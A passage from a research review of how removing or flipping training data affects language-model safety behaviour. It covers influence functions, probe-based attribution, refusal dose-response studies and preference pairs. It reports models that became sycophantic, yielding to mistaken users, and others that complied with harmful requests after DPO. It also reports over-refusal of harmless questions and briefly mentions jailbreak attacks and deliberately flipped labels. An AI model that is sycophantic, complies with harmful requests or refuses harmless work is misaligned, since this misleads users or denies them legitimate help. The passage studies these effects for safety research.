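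Heo and colleagues compared both estimates with the results of retraining on six combinations of small models and datasets, again using groups of similar examples. The rank correlation between the usual sum and the retraining results ranged from strong on handwritten digits to almost zero on harder tasks. Adding the interaction term raised the correlation in all six cases, by up to 0.67. They retrained only small models, so the improvement may not carry over to a reward model with billions of weights.

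### Applying influence functions to preference data

A language model's Hessian is far too large to invert. DataInf, a method that Min and colleagues use, replaces the inverse with a sum over training examples. With $v_j$ for the gradient of comparison $j$ and $\lambda$ for a small positive constant, the approximation is

$$H^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(I-\frac{v_jv_j^{\top}}{\lambda+v_j^{\top}v_j}\right).$$

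DataInf computes the exact inverse of each example's contribution, $v_jv_j^{\top}+\lambda I$, and then averages the inverses, whereas the influence formula averages the contributions before inverting. This change reduces the calculation to dot products between gradients, but it can badly distort the size of an estimate.

In the ten-comparison example, the exact inverse is $1/0.16=6.25$, while DataInf with $\lambda=0.01$ gives about 16.3. DataInf would therefore predict that withdrawing three comparisons shifts $w$ by −0.98, about twice the real shift of −0.47. The order of the ten scores would not change, because all of them are multiplied by the same number. In a model with many weights, the distortion varies by direction, so it can change the order too.

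Min and colleagues trained reward models based on the language model Llama-3-8B using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Each comparison's gradient still contained 42 million numbers and took up 160MB. The team shuffled these numbers, flipped some of their signs at random and summed them into about 65,000 bins, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. This cut each gradient to 256KB, and the storage for 100,000 comparisons from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes. Compression took 11.1 hours, but computing the influence scores afterwards took only 92 seconds.

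To test whether the scores could find bad labels, researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and flipped some labels to create a bias. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers in one experiment, and 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers in another. They then scored every comparison against a validation set in which the preferred answers were concise or less sycophantic.

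Influence scores ranked a randomly chosen flipped comparison as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80.0% of the time for length and 71.1% for sycophancy, where 50% is chance. The best of the simpler scoring methods, which used the reward model's confidence in the label, reached 61.6% and 58.5%. Influence scores also identified more flipped labels than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro at the same proportion of false alarms.

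Those results are better than the alternatives but would be a poor basis for automatic deletion. To catch 80% of the labels flipped towards sycophancy, a developer would also have to flag about 51% of the unflipped comparisons, which is roughly 7,300 false alarms for 500 correct detections.

Influence scores also found errors that nobody had planted. Min and colleagues asked people to check the 100 comparisons in the original data that scored as most harmful to the preference for concise answers. The checkers judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied, compared with 13 mislabelled in a random sample of 100.

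The team then retrained reward models after reversing the labels with the worst scores. With 6.26% of labels reversed, accuracy on the less sycophantic validation set rose from 55.6% to 71.9%, while accuracy on comparisons where people had preferred the more sycophantic answer fell from 74% to 68%. The gain probably overstates the improvement on new data because the validation set had only 171 comparisons, and the team had also used them to calculate the scores. Unlike deletion, reversing a label also teaches the opposite preference. The team did not train a policy in this experiment.

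### Pruning a preference dataset

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tested deletion directly. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B on about 8,500 human comparisons of short summaries. They scored each comparison by its average influence on 100 validation pairs, removed those with the worst scores, and retrained from the same starting model.

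Removing the worst 10% improved test accuracy by 1.5%, but with only 1,000 test pairs, this gain was not statistically significant. The result suggests that a developer could withdraw some carefully chosen comparisons without hurting the reward model. However, contributors do not leave based on their influence scores.

They also removed the comparisons that looked most helpful, which is closer to the withdrawal a developer would fear. Gradient similarity, a simpler method than influence, worked better here. It replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix and measures only whether a training example and a validation example push the weights in the same direction. Removing the top 30% by gradient similarity reduced the reward model to chance accuracy, whereas removing the top 30% by influence left it at about 56%. A more elaborate formula therefore does not guarantee a better ranking, at least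 in a study this small.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used DataInf to study behaviour instead of label quality. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset and tested them on toxicity, stereotypes, ethics, truthfulness and privacy. On average, recognition of unethical acts improved, but agreement with stereotypes rose by 150% and truthfulness fell by 25%.

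To trace these changes to the data, they adapted DataInf to each training stage, using the loss for imitating answers, the reward model's loss or the DPO loss. For each behaviour, the test examples paired the model's outputs from before and after a training stage. They then divided each training example's score by the largest in the dataset and averaged the results to get a contribution between −1 and 1. For DPO on their largest Pythia model, the contribution was 0.124 for privacy and 0.025 for toxicity.

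These influence scores do not predict what a withdrawal would do. Because they are divided by the largest score, a single extreme example can shrink the average. The team did not check any score by retraining. They note that the scores match the behavioural changes they observed, but the test examples already contained those changes. They also justify DataInf by calling the training losses convex. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the difference between two rewards, but a neural network produces those rewards, so the loss is not generally convex in the network's weights. For reinforcement learning, the influence scores cover only the reward model, not how the policy responds to it.

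### Comparing activations instead of gradients

Probe-based attribution doesn't use the Hessian. Xiao and Aranguri developed it to explain a side effect of DPO in OLMo 2 7B, an open language model (*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire, 2026). Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request, but complied 95% of the time when the prompt added "no more than 50 words".

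The method uses activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. Let $a(x,y)$ be the average activations of the model from before DPO as it reads prompt $x$ with answer $y$. Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts on which the earlier model refused and the later one complied. For each prompt they subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, then averaged the differences into a behaviour vector:

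$$b=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{k=1}^{150}\big[a(x_k,y_k^{\text{after}})-a(x_k,y_k^{\text{before}})\big].$$

Each training comparison has a vector, $d_i=a(x_i,y_w)-a(x_i,y_l)$, which is the preferred answer's vector minus the other answer's. The comparison's attribution score is the cosine similarity between $b$ and $d_i$, which is high when the change a model learns from the comparison is in the same direction as the unwanted behaviour. Most of the top-scoring comparisons contained harmful requests with detailed style instructions, and the answer labelled as preferred complied while the other refused.

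Xiao and Aranguri checked the scores by repeating the DPO training. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 comparisons reduced harmful responses on 120 held-out prompts by 63% compared with training on the full dataset. Scoring the dataset with the probe cost about $30, against $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for GPT-5-mini as a judge. Removing 30,000 comparisons chosen by either alternative worked less well, but both alternatives did better than the probe for the smallest removals tested. Removing the comparisons also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

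Because models wrote and graded the answers in this dataset, Xiao and Aranguri could also remove whole sources. When they left out every comparison that included an answer from any of four models selected from the 20, the harmful behaviour fell by 84%. This is similar to a few large contributors withdrawing their data, although human annotators usually supply judgements and these models supplied answers. The four ranking methods they tried each selected a different set of four models, so it was difficult to identify the most important contributors.

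In *Concept Influence* (2026), Kowal and colleagues show that simple probe methods are first-order approximations of an influence-function method that targets a concept rather than a particular output. But a probe method that works for one behaviour may not work for another. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that probe-based filtering failed to remove sycophancy.

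### Ranking examples and predicting the size of a change

A method can find relevant examples without predicting how much a model would change if those examples were removed from its training data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) separates tests of these two abilities. Retrieval tests measure whether a method ranks known supporting examples first, while the linear datamodeling score measures how well it predicts the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data.

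Even the linear datamodeling score usually measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) calculates it as a rank correlation across 100 models, each retrained on a random half of the training data. If a method predicted that three withdrawals would lower refusals by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points, and the actual drops were 2, 9 and 30 points, its rank correlation would be a perfect 1. A random half is also unlikely to leave out everything one specialist contributed.

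An experiment by Rosser and Lee (2026) shows that one attribution method can find more of the harmful examples than another but change the model's behaviour less. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave misaligned answers to 18.7% of their test questions. For each attribution method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model. An influence-function method called EK-FAC removed 4,249 of the financial examples, but 12.2% of answers were still misaligned. A method based on activations removed only 4,058 but reduced the rate to 6.1%. The examples evidently differed in how much they affected the model's behaviour, which the count of correct detections did not capture.

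Rosser and Lee also ranked about 25,000 ordinary training examples by their influence on seven behaviours, such as using bold text or presenting both sides of an issue. Removing the top 10% or 25% was generally no more effective than removing the same number at random. Refusal was the main exception. Most of the other behaviours don't seem to have come from a small set of examples that a ranking could identify.

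Examples with high individual scores do not necessarily have a strong combined effect either. When Heo and colleagues used the usual influence scores to select 5% of a training pool for an 8-billion-parameter model, the model averaged 57.3 across seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selection. On small models, they found that this method picked many similar examples and neglected other kinds.

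Predictions for a whole dataset may be more reliable. Before training begins, Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* forecasts which behaviours DPO will strengthen or weaken, and its forecasts explain about 90% of the variation in what the model learns. However, the effect of removing one person's feedback from the dataset may be much smaller than the errors in these forecasts.

A developer who needs to know the size of a data effect can calibrate the estimates by retraining without a few other groups of records and comparing the real changes with the predicted ones. Those groups should be similar to the withdrawal in size and content. In the ten-comparison example, the influence estimate is 94% of the real shift in $w$ when one comparison is removed, 80% when three are removed and 54% when six are removed. A correction calibrated on small withdrawals would therefore underestimate the effect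 of a large one.

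## Retraining without some of the demonstrations or critiques

Attribution scores are predictions, and the way to check them is to retrain the model without the records. Several research groups have trained otherwise identical models on different amounts of safety data, usually to find out how much a developer needs to collect. Their results are also relevant to withdrawal because each model learns only from its own dataset, so any difference between two models comes from the data and not from the method used to remove it.

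### How many refusals a model needs

An early experiment suggested that a model needs only a small number of safety demonstrations to give safer answers. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added between 100 and 2,000 safety demonstrations to 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The harmful requests came from a public Anthropic dataset, and GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers, most of which were refusals. Without these demonstrations, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the team checked by hand. Adding 100 demonstrations made its answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

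Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, used newer models and separated the refusal statement from the reasons for refusing. They took harmful requests from Bianchi's dataset and had a language model rewrite each answer in three forms: the statement alone, the reasons alone, and both together. They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 256 to 2,048 of these answers, mixed with ordinary instructions.

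The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first figure in each cell is the share of harmful requests the model answered. The second is the share of questions it answered from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. A perfect model would score 0% and 100%.

| Safety examples | Refusal statement only | Statement and reasons | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
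| 256 | 3% / 48% | 2% / 39% | 2% / 71% |
| 512 | 0% / 32% | 1% / 37% | 2% / 75% |
| 1,024 | 1% / 24% | 0% / 36% | 3% / 71% |
| 2,048 | 1% / 16% | 0% / 35% | 2% / 70% |

If a developer with 2,048 examples lost a random half of them, the row for 1,024 would approximate the retrained reference. Even losing seven-eighths would hardly affect refusals of harmful requests. Over-refusal would change more. The model trained on bare refusal statements answered 16% of the harmless questions with 2,048 examples and 48% with 256, so a withdrawal would have made it more useful. The smallest set was still enough to teach the model to refuse, so the experiment doesn't show how few examples would be too few.

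The results are also noisy. On a second set of malicious requests, three of the four models trained on reasons alone complied more often after 512 training examples than after 256. Gemma-2-9B's compliance rate rose from 3% to 11%, then fell to 4% with 2,048 examples. The rise may be chance, since there is no obvious reason extra safety data would cause it.

For reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, the content of the examples can matter more than the number. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety examples. They tested it on 50 harmful questions, asked plainly and through two kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals). Using 1,000 examples instead of 100 substantially reduced successful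 attacks for every style of reasoning they compared, but slightly increased over-refusal.

The differences between styles were large, however. Attacks on the original model succeeded 63.3% of the time. After training on 1,000 examples whose reasoning firmly rejected the request, the rate was 6.7%. It was 38.0% with the same number of examples in DeepSeek-R1's default style, and still 63.3% with a fixed refusal and no reasoning. But on a larger model, Qwen3-14B, the fixed refusal cut the rate from 60.0% to 1.3%.

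Some safety examples even made models less safe. In many of DeepSeek-R1's answers, the reasoning rejected the harmful request but wavered on whether to go along with the jailbreak's framing, such as playing a character. Zhang and colleagues compared datasets of 250 examples each and found that excluding every example with flawed reasoning lowered attack success from 45.0% to 21.0%, but excluding all the flawed examples except the wavering ones brought no improvement. A withdrawal that happened to remove the wavering examples could therefore make a model safer.

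### Deleting safety data from a full training mix

The dose-response studies added safety examples to a mix that had almost none, so their results may not predict the effect of deleting examples from a full dataset. A production dataset contains incidental refusals in its ordinary conversations, far more data of every other kind, and often several overlapping safety datasets. A model may learn to refuse from the first 500 safety examples and learn almost nothing new from the last 500. The studies also used fairly uniform datasets in which models had written or rewritten the answers, so removing one person's work might have a quite different effect.

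*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open training recipe, reports the effect of removing safety data from the demonstrations. The full set has 939,344 prompts, of which 110,983 (11.8%) come from three safety datasets. An 8-billion-parameter model retrained without those datasets averaged 74.7 on six safety tests, compared with 93.1 for the model trained on the full set. Most other skills changed little. The general knowledge score went from 62.1 to 62.0, and the school mathematics score from 76.2 to 76.9.

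The missing data caused this 18.4-point fall, but the model kept much of its safety score. The remaining data probably contained some refusals, since it included 100,000 conversations between users and GPT-4. The model may also have avoided some unsafe answers before it saw any demonstrations. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model answered unsafely on 39.0% of requests in one benchmark, compared with 3.0% after the demonstration stage of its Instruct version. A base model may be "safe" on the other 61% partly because it fails to follow the request. The comparison also covers the whole demonstration stage, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the safety datasets.

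Deleting a similar number of ordinary conversations did not lower the safety score. Without the 100,000 GPT-4 conversations, the Tulu model's safety score rose slightly, to 95.2, while its score on a test of general chat quality dropped from 12.4 to 7.5. The rise in safety could be chance, but the earlier 18.4-point fall in safety is much harder to explain that way, because the 8-billion-parameter model's overall average varied by only 0.3 points across five runs with different random seeds.

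The experiment covers only the demonstration stage. *Tulu 3* reuses prompts from the same three safety datasets in preference training, so a developer who honoured a withdrawal would have to remove those prompts there too.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) removed a random 20% of the same data, about 188,000 examples, and retrained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with three random seeds each. They then attacked the models by adding an optimised string of characters to each harmful request. The attacks' success rate changed by between −2.0 and +4.3 points. A random 20% would include about 22,000 examples from the safety datasets, and the remaining 89,000 or so were evidently enough to preserve most of the models' resistance.

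The same team also removed the 20% of examples whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. This removed about 40% of two of the safety datasets, or roughly 40,000 examples, but attacks succeeded less often on all four models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate fell from 11.7% to 7.0%. Removing tens of thousands of safety demonstrations from a large training mix can therefore leave a model no easier to attack. But the team selected these examples for their likely harm, and most of the removed examples came from other datasets.

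### Harmless examples and over-refusal

Losing examples of helpful responses can also damage a model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a multilingual safety dataset in which, without extra harmless requests, short task requests would be paired almost only with refusals. A model trained on that data could learn to refuse short requests that begin with "Write" or "Explain". To prevent this, the dataset includes harmless requests that a language model made by rewriting harmful prompts, keeping their structure and, where possible, their sensitive words.

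Zhang and colleagues usually trained on a mix of 1,000 safety examples and 100 harmless questions. When they left out the harmless questions, attack success fell from 4.0–7.3% to 1.3–2.0%, but the highest over-refusal rate rose from 12.0% to 54.7%. The measured benefit of the harmless questions may be somewhat too high, because they and the 150 test questions both came from XSTest.

The proportion of refusals in the training data can matter as well as their number. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports an experiment on a Brazilian Portuguese model that increased the refusal examples while holding the amount of general data fixed. The general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, although it was measured on only 34 prompts. If many users withdrew their everyday conversations, the proportion of refusals would also rise, even if no one added any. Withdrawing these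 conversations may therefore affect alignment behaviour even when they have nothing to do with safety.

In a large mix, over-refusal also seems to be less stable than resistance to attack. When Reddy and colleagues deleted their random 20%, over-refusal changed by between −9.3 and +4.4 points. Llama 3.2 1B changed the most, from refusing 70.9% of harmless test requests to refusing 61.6%, a difference of about three standard errors. The changes in the other models were small enough to be due to chance.

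Uniform wording is another cause of over-refusal. In Kim and Kim's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% of the harmless XSTest questions after training on reasons alone. Adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every explanation cut this to 44%, even though the phrase is unrelated to refusing. Replacing the usual refusal statements with 15 differently worded ones raised the share of harmless questions answered from 39% to 55%. A withdrawal that leaves only one or two authors' refusals might therefore increase over-refusal by making the wording more uniform. This is an inference, because Kim and Kim varied the phrasing themselves and did not remove anyone's work.

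### Losing the only examples of one kind

Even if a model needs only a few demonstrations, withdrawing one person's work could matter if that person wrote most of them. InstructGPT's contractors wrote an average of about 325 demonstrations each, roughly the amount of safety data that made a clear difference in the 2023 experiment. One person could therefore have written enough refusals to teach a small model to refuse. If dozens of contractors wrote thousands of refusals, removing one contractor's would change little.

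If one specialist wrote all the refusals of some kind and they are withdrawn, the retrained model has to generalise from the refusals that remain. Models generalise fairly well between categories of harm, as Del Pinal and colleagues found, but less well between formats. Bianchi and colleagues phrased their safety examples either as questions ("How do I break into a house?") or as instructions to write a guide to doing so. Models trained only on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on instructions or an even mixture. They were still safer than a model trained with no safety examples, so a developer who lost every refusal of a request phrased as an instruction would lose only part of the protection.

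Kim and Kim showed how narrow such an effect can be. They used 256 harmful requests, each containing one of five words: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". In each training run, they added a refusal statement only to the roughly 51 answers to requests containing one of these words. The other answers gave only reasons. The resulting model answered fewer harmless questions containing that word than a model trained on reasons alone. For "shoot", the share of harmless questions answered fell from 88% to 72%.

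The effect extended beyond the chosen word. The comparison model answered harmless questions about money 60% of the time. This rate fell to 36% when "money" was the target, and to 42% in each of the other four runs. The average over all five words fell by only 4 to 7 points, so the developers would have missed most of the change caused by 51 records if they had looked only at that average.

Losing the safety demonstrations in one language could resemble losing either a format or a category of harm. Which one it resembles probably depends on how well the model already connects that language with the others. A developer could test this by retraining a smaller model without any demonstrations in that language.

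### Removing a critique and the answer it produced

Withdrawing a critique is more complicated because the critique often affects the model through another record. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a question about mixing cleaning products. A reviewer points out the danger, and an editor rewrites the answer as a safety warning. The developer then trains on the rewritten answer, either as a demonstration or as the preferred answer in a comparison with the original.

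If the reviewer withdraws and the developer deletes only the comment, the rewritten answer stays in the training set. If the comment was never training text, retraining uses the same data as before, so deleting the comment has no effect, and the answer still reflects the reviewer's judgement. To remove that influence, the developer needs a record of which critique led to which revision, and must delete the revision or have someone redo it without the comment. If the critique also trained a feedback model, as in HelpSteer3, the developer would have to retrain that model and regenerate any revisions that relied on it.

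In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues tested whether critiques improve revisions by asking models to revise harmful answers directly, without first writing a critique. Small models' revisions scored lower for harmlessness without critiques, but large models' revisions were not noticeably different. This suggests that a capable model could replace some withdrawn revisions without the original critiques, at least where a written principle already covers the problem.

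Explanations that remain in the training text have a clearer effect, mainly on over-refusal. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 15 models on 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 refusals, with or without a short reflection on the request before each refusal. Llama-2-70B answered 96% of XSTest's harmless questions when trained with reflections written by GPT-4, and 64% when trained without reflections. It complied with at most 1% of harmful requests in either case. Using Llama-2-7B, they also varied the share of refusals with reflections from none to all in steps of one-tenth. Over-refusal decreased as the share grew, so removing some of the reflections would probably reduce the benefit without eliminating it.

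Dropping explanations can weaken refusals too. When Kim and Kim kept the refusal statements but left out the reasons, Mistral-7B complied with 27% of requests on jailbreak tests, up from 16%. For Llama-3.1-8B the rise was smaller, from 21% to 25%. Llama also answered more harmless questions, 60% instead of 39%, when the refusal statement came at the end of the answer rather than the start. Because a model writes its answer in order, reasons have more influence on whether it refuses when they come before the refusal statement.

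These explanations discuss a request instead of finding fault with an answer, and language models wrote or rewrote them, so they are not quite human critiques. None of the three experiments removed human critiques along with the revisions based on them and then measured the safety of the retrained model. Doing so would take at least two retrained models, one without the critiques and one without the critiques or the revisions. Comparing them would show how much of the critiques' influence survived in the revised answers.

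## Retraining without some of the preference comparisons

A safety demonstration usually contains an example of the behaviour it teaches, such as a refusal of a dangerous request. A preference comparison teaches the difference between two answers, and a model can learn a behaviour from thousands of these differences even if none of the pairs contains an example of it. Deleting comparisons can therefore have less predictable effects than deleting demonstrations.

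### How DPO made a model give in to mistaken users

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues measured how readily the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model abandons a correct answer. The model first answers a multiple-choice question correctly. The user then objects, such as by asking "Are you sure?" or saying that an expert disagrees, and the model answers again. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of conversations in which the model switches to a wrong answer, averaged over 1,000 questions and 11 objections.

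The model switched 12.5% of the time after training on demonstrations and 31.6% of the time after DPO. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate only slightly, to 33.0%.

These figures depend on the choice of questions and objections. The study used only questions that all 49 of its models could answer, which excluded about 93% of the question bank and left mostly easy ones. None of the 11 objections proposed a wrong answer. Six other objections did propose one, and the model changed its answer in response to them 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after. DPO made a difference only where the model had previously kept its answer.

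### Pairs that contain no sycophancy

Blank and colleagues found only 11 pairs in which a user corrects a fact among the 260,000 in Dolci, the DPO dataset. None of those 11 shows a model giving in to a mistaken user.

They also had a language model judge how much the answers in each pair endorsed the user's views. About 5.9% of preferred answers agreed with the user, compared with 6.4% of rejected answers. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the preferred answer just 10.6% of the time. Taken individually, the pairs seem to discourage sycophancy.

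The behaviour came from the models that wrote the answers. In the 125,000 pairs where one answer was labelled better only because a larger model wrote it, the answers came from Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. On the same test, the larger model gives in 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. Training on these pairs alone raised Olmo's rate to 38.1% (the paper's main text gives 35%). When the researchers swapped the labels so that the smaller model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so the difference came entirely from which answer was labelled better.

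The swap did not improve the model. Its accuracy on the full question bank was 39.3%, compared with 57.7% for the model trained on the original labels, partly because many of its answers were cut off by the length limit before they reached an option. It still gave in to 81.7% of the objections that named a wrong answer.

The Bradley-Terry model helps explain how neutral pairs can carry such a signal. Suppose model $C$ writes every preferred answer and model $R$ writes every other answer, with probabilities $p_C(y\mid x)$ and $p_R(y\mid x)$. Given two unlabelled answers, one from each model, the probability that $C$ wrote $y_1$ is

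$$\frac{p_C(y_1\mid x)\,p_R(y_2\mid x)}{p_C(y_1\mid x)\,p_R(y_2\mid x)+p_C(y_2\mid x)\,p_R(y_1\mid x)}=\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1\mid x)}{p_R(y_1\mid x)}-\ln\frac{p_C(y_2\mid x)}{p_R(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward $r(x,y)=\ln\big(p_C(y\mid x)/p_R(y\mid x)\big)$. The reward that best explains the labels therefore favours anything $C$ is more likely to write than $R$, whether or not it makes an answer better. A policy that generalises from this reward may also adopt $C$'s tendencies on prompts unlike those in the dataset. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the reward, while deleting pairs at random leaves the ideal reward unchanged and only gives the model less data to learn it from.

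If this explanation is right, the trained model's sycophancy should depend on the ratio between the two writers' rates. Blank and colleagues tested this with 15 pairs of writers and found that the logarithm of the ratio explained 76% of the variation. With Qwen3-4B (6.7%) preferred over Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%), the trained model gave in 28.0% of the time, more often than either writer. With OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) preferred over OLMo-2-7B (46.4%), it gave in only 11.9% of the time, although both writers were much more sycophantic than the Qwen models.

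The contrast between the answers also matters more than the preferred answers alone. Training the model to imitate only the preferred answers in Dolci raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other training methods that use both answers raised it at least as much as DPO did.

### Deleting pairs from the dataset

Blank and colleagues first tried to remove sycophancy with probe-based attribution, which had worked well on harmful compliance in OLMo 2. They deleted up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs and retrained, but sycophancy did not fall.

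They then tried logit-linear selection, which scores each pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure raises the model's probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring Qwen pairs produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random ones under Olmo's usual settings, and less than 3 percentage points more under settings from the method's original paper. Deleting the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs did not help either. The method did pick out more sycophantic subsets of an older preference dataset, so it can work when some pairs carry much more of the signal than others.

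Random subsets of the Qwen pairs show how the behaviour grows with the amount of data:

| Random pairs used for DPO | Sycophantic agreement rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| all 125,000 | 38.1% |

Because training on 75,000 pairs almost reproduces the full DPO model's 31.6% rate, the researchers conclude that a developer could remove over 70% of Dolci without affecting sycophancy. They did not test that deletion, and the conclusion depends on which pairs are removed. All 75,000 came from the Qwen half of the dataset. A random 29% of Dolci would include only about 36,000 Qwen pairs, and judging by the table, those alone would give a rate of about 23%. The other pairs would raise the rate, but perhaps not to 31.6%.

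Randomly deleting comparisons reduces sycophancy, but slowly. Cutting the dataset by a quarter, from 100,000 pairs to 75,000, removes less than a tenth of the increase in sycophancy.

### Diffuse and concentrated signals

A signal is diffuse when many pairs each contribute a little to a behaviour, and concentrated when a small share of them contributes most of it. Suppose 100,000 pairs raise the rate of a behaviour by 20 points. If they contribute equally and their effects add up, deleting 10,000 pairs removes only 2 points, even with a perfect ranking. If 5,000 pairs contribute 16 of the points, deleting those could remove most of the increase.

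Rankings are also less reliable when a signal is spread across many pairs. If the pairs' true contributions are nearly equal, estimation errors largely determine their order, so deleting the top-ranked pairs is much like deleting pairs at random.

The harmful compliance that Xiao and Aranguri studied was much more concentrated. Deleting 8% of the pairs removed 63% of it, and swapping the labels on the same pairs removed 78%, according to their Goodfire report. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer was a refusal and the rejected one complied, so a developer who lost those pairs would probably see harmful compliance rise.

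One dataset can contain both kinds of signal. Goodfire found that DPO on Dolci also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, particularly those framed as fiction. It traced this change to clusters of pairs in which the preferred answer accepted the framing and the other refused. After correcting the data, it trained a model that refused such requests and kept most of DPO's other benefits.

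Goodfire measured almost no overall change in sycophancy from DPO, although its models began to praise users for nonsensical physics theories. These results do not contradict those of Blank and colleagues, because Goodfire trained mainly Llama models and used different tests. But a developer who relied on Goodfire's overall sycophancy score would have had no reason to look for either problem.

When deletion fails, a developer can change how the model learns from the data. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, planted five traits, including overconfidence and avoidance of conflict, in 5% of the demonstrations and 5% of the preference pairs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Deleting the individual words that expressed a trait was less reliable for broad traits than for narrow ones. Three other methods worked more consistently. One of them subtracts a score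 for the trait, $s_u$, from the reward:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s_u(x,y),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. This requires the developer to know which trait to look for and have a way to measure it. With a negative $\lambda$, the same formula strengthens a trait, so a developer might use it to restore a wanted behaviour that a withdrawal had weakened.

### Removing safety comparisons

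Safety comparisons are closer to the feedback a developer would fear losing. In *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO, first on helpfulness rankings and then on harmlessness rankings. The rankings came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which experts ranked pairs of answers separately for each quality.

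An automatic safety classifier identified 577 pairs, 2.14% of the total, in which the answer labelled less harmful was clearly more dangerous. Deleting them made the model significantly safer under the same training settings. However, the model also became less helpful, by about as much as if the researchers had kept all the data and trained harder for safety, so the deletion did not improve the trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

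If withdrawing some comparisons made a model slightly less safe, a developer might restore its safety by weakening the KL penalty in safety training. Tran and colleagues found that doing this raises safety and often lowers helpfulness, so a safety score alone would not show any resulting loss of helpfulness.

The researchers also tried to remove a bias towards refusing. They gave the model 500 prompts made of random words and compared its scores for each possible next word before and after safety training. Scores for words that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", rose much more than scores for other words, even though the prompts asked for nothing harmful. Retraining without nearly 2,000 pairs containing answers that began this way, about 7% of the dataset, left a similar bias. The published results compare models trained for different numbers of steps, 200 and 300, so they show that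 the bias survived but not whether it shrank.

One possible reason is that safety comparisons also teach a model to avoid harmful answers. As harmful answers become less likely, other answers must become more likely, and refusals are an obvious alternative even if the remaining data contains few of them. If so, a model could keep some tendency to refuse after losing many comparisons that explicitly reward refusals. But Tran and colleagues measured a bias on meaningless prompts, which doesn't establish that the model would still refuse the right requests.

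They also found that the amount of data for a category of harm did not predict how safe the model was in that category. Models that earlier researchers had trained on PKU-SafeRLHF were unusually weak on adult content, even though the dataset had about as many comparisons for it as for other categories and the labels were not noticeably worse. Counting the withdrawn records in each category is therefore not enough to decide which behaviours to test.

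### Safety and chat scores after removal

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, retrained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters after changing a dataset of about 102,000 safety comparisons. They scored how strongly each pair favoured safe behaviour, using interpretable features of the reward model's activations. They then deleted the pairs with the lowest scores or reversed the labels of those with the highest. A benchmark measured how well the new models judged answers in safety and in ordinary chat:

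| Change to the data | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Delete a random 4% | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Delete the lowest-scoring 4% | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Reverse a random 5% | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Reverse the highest-scoring 5% | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

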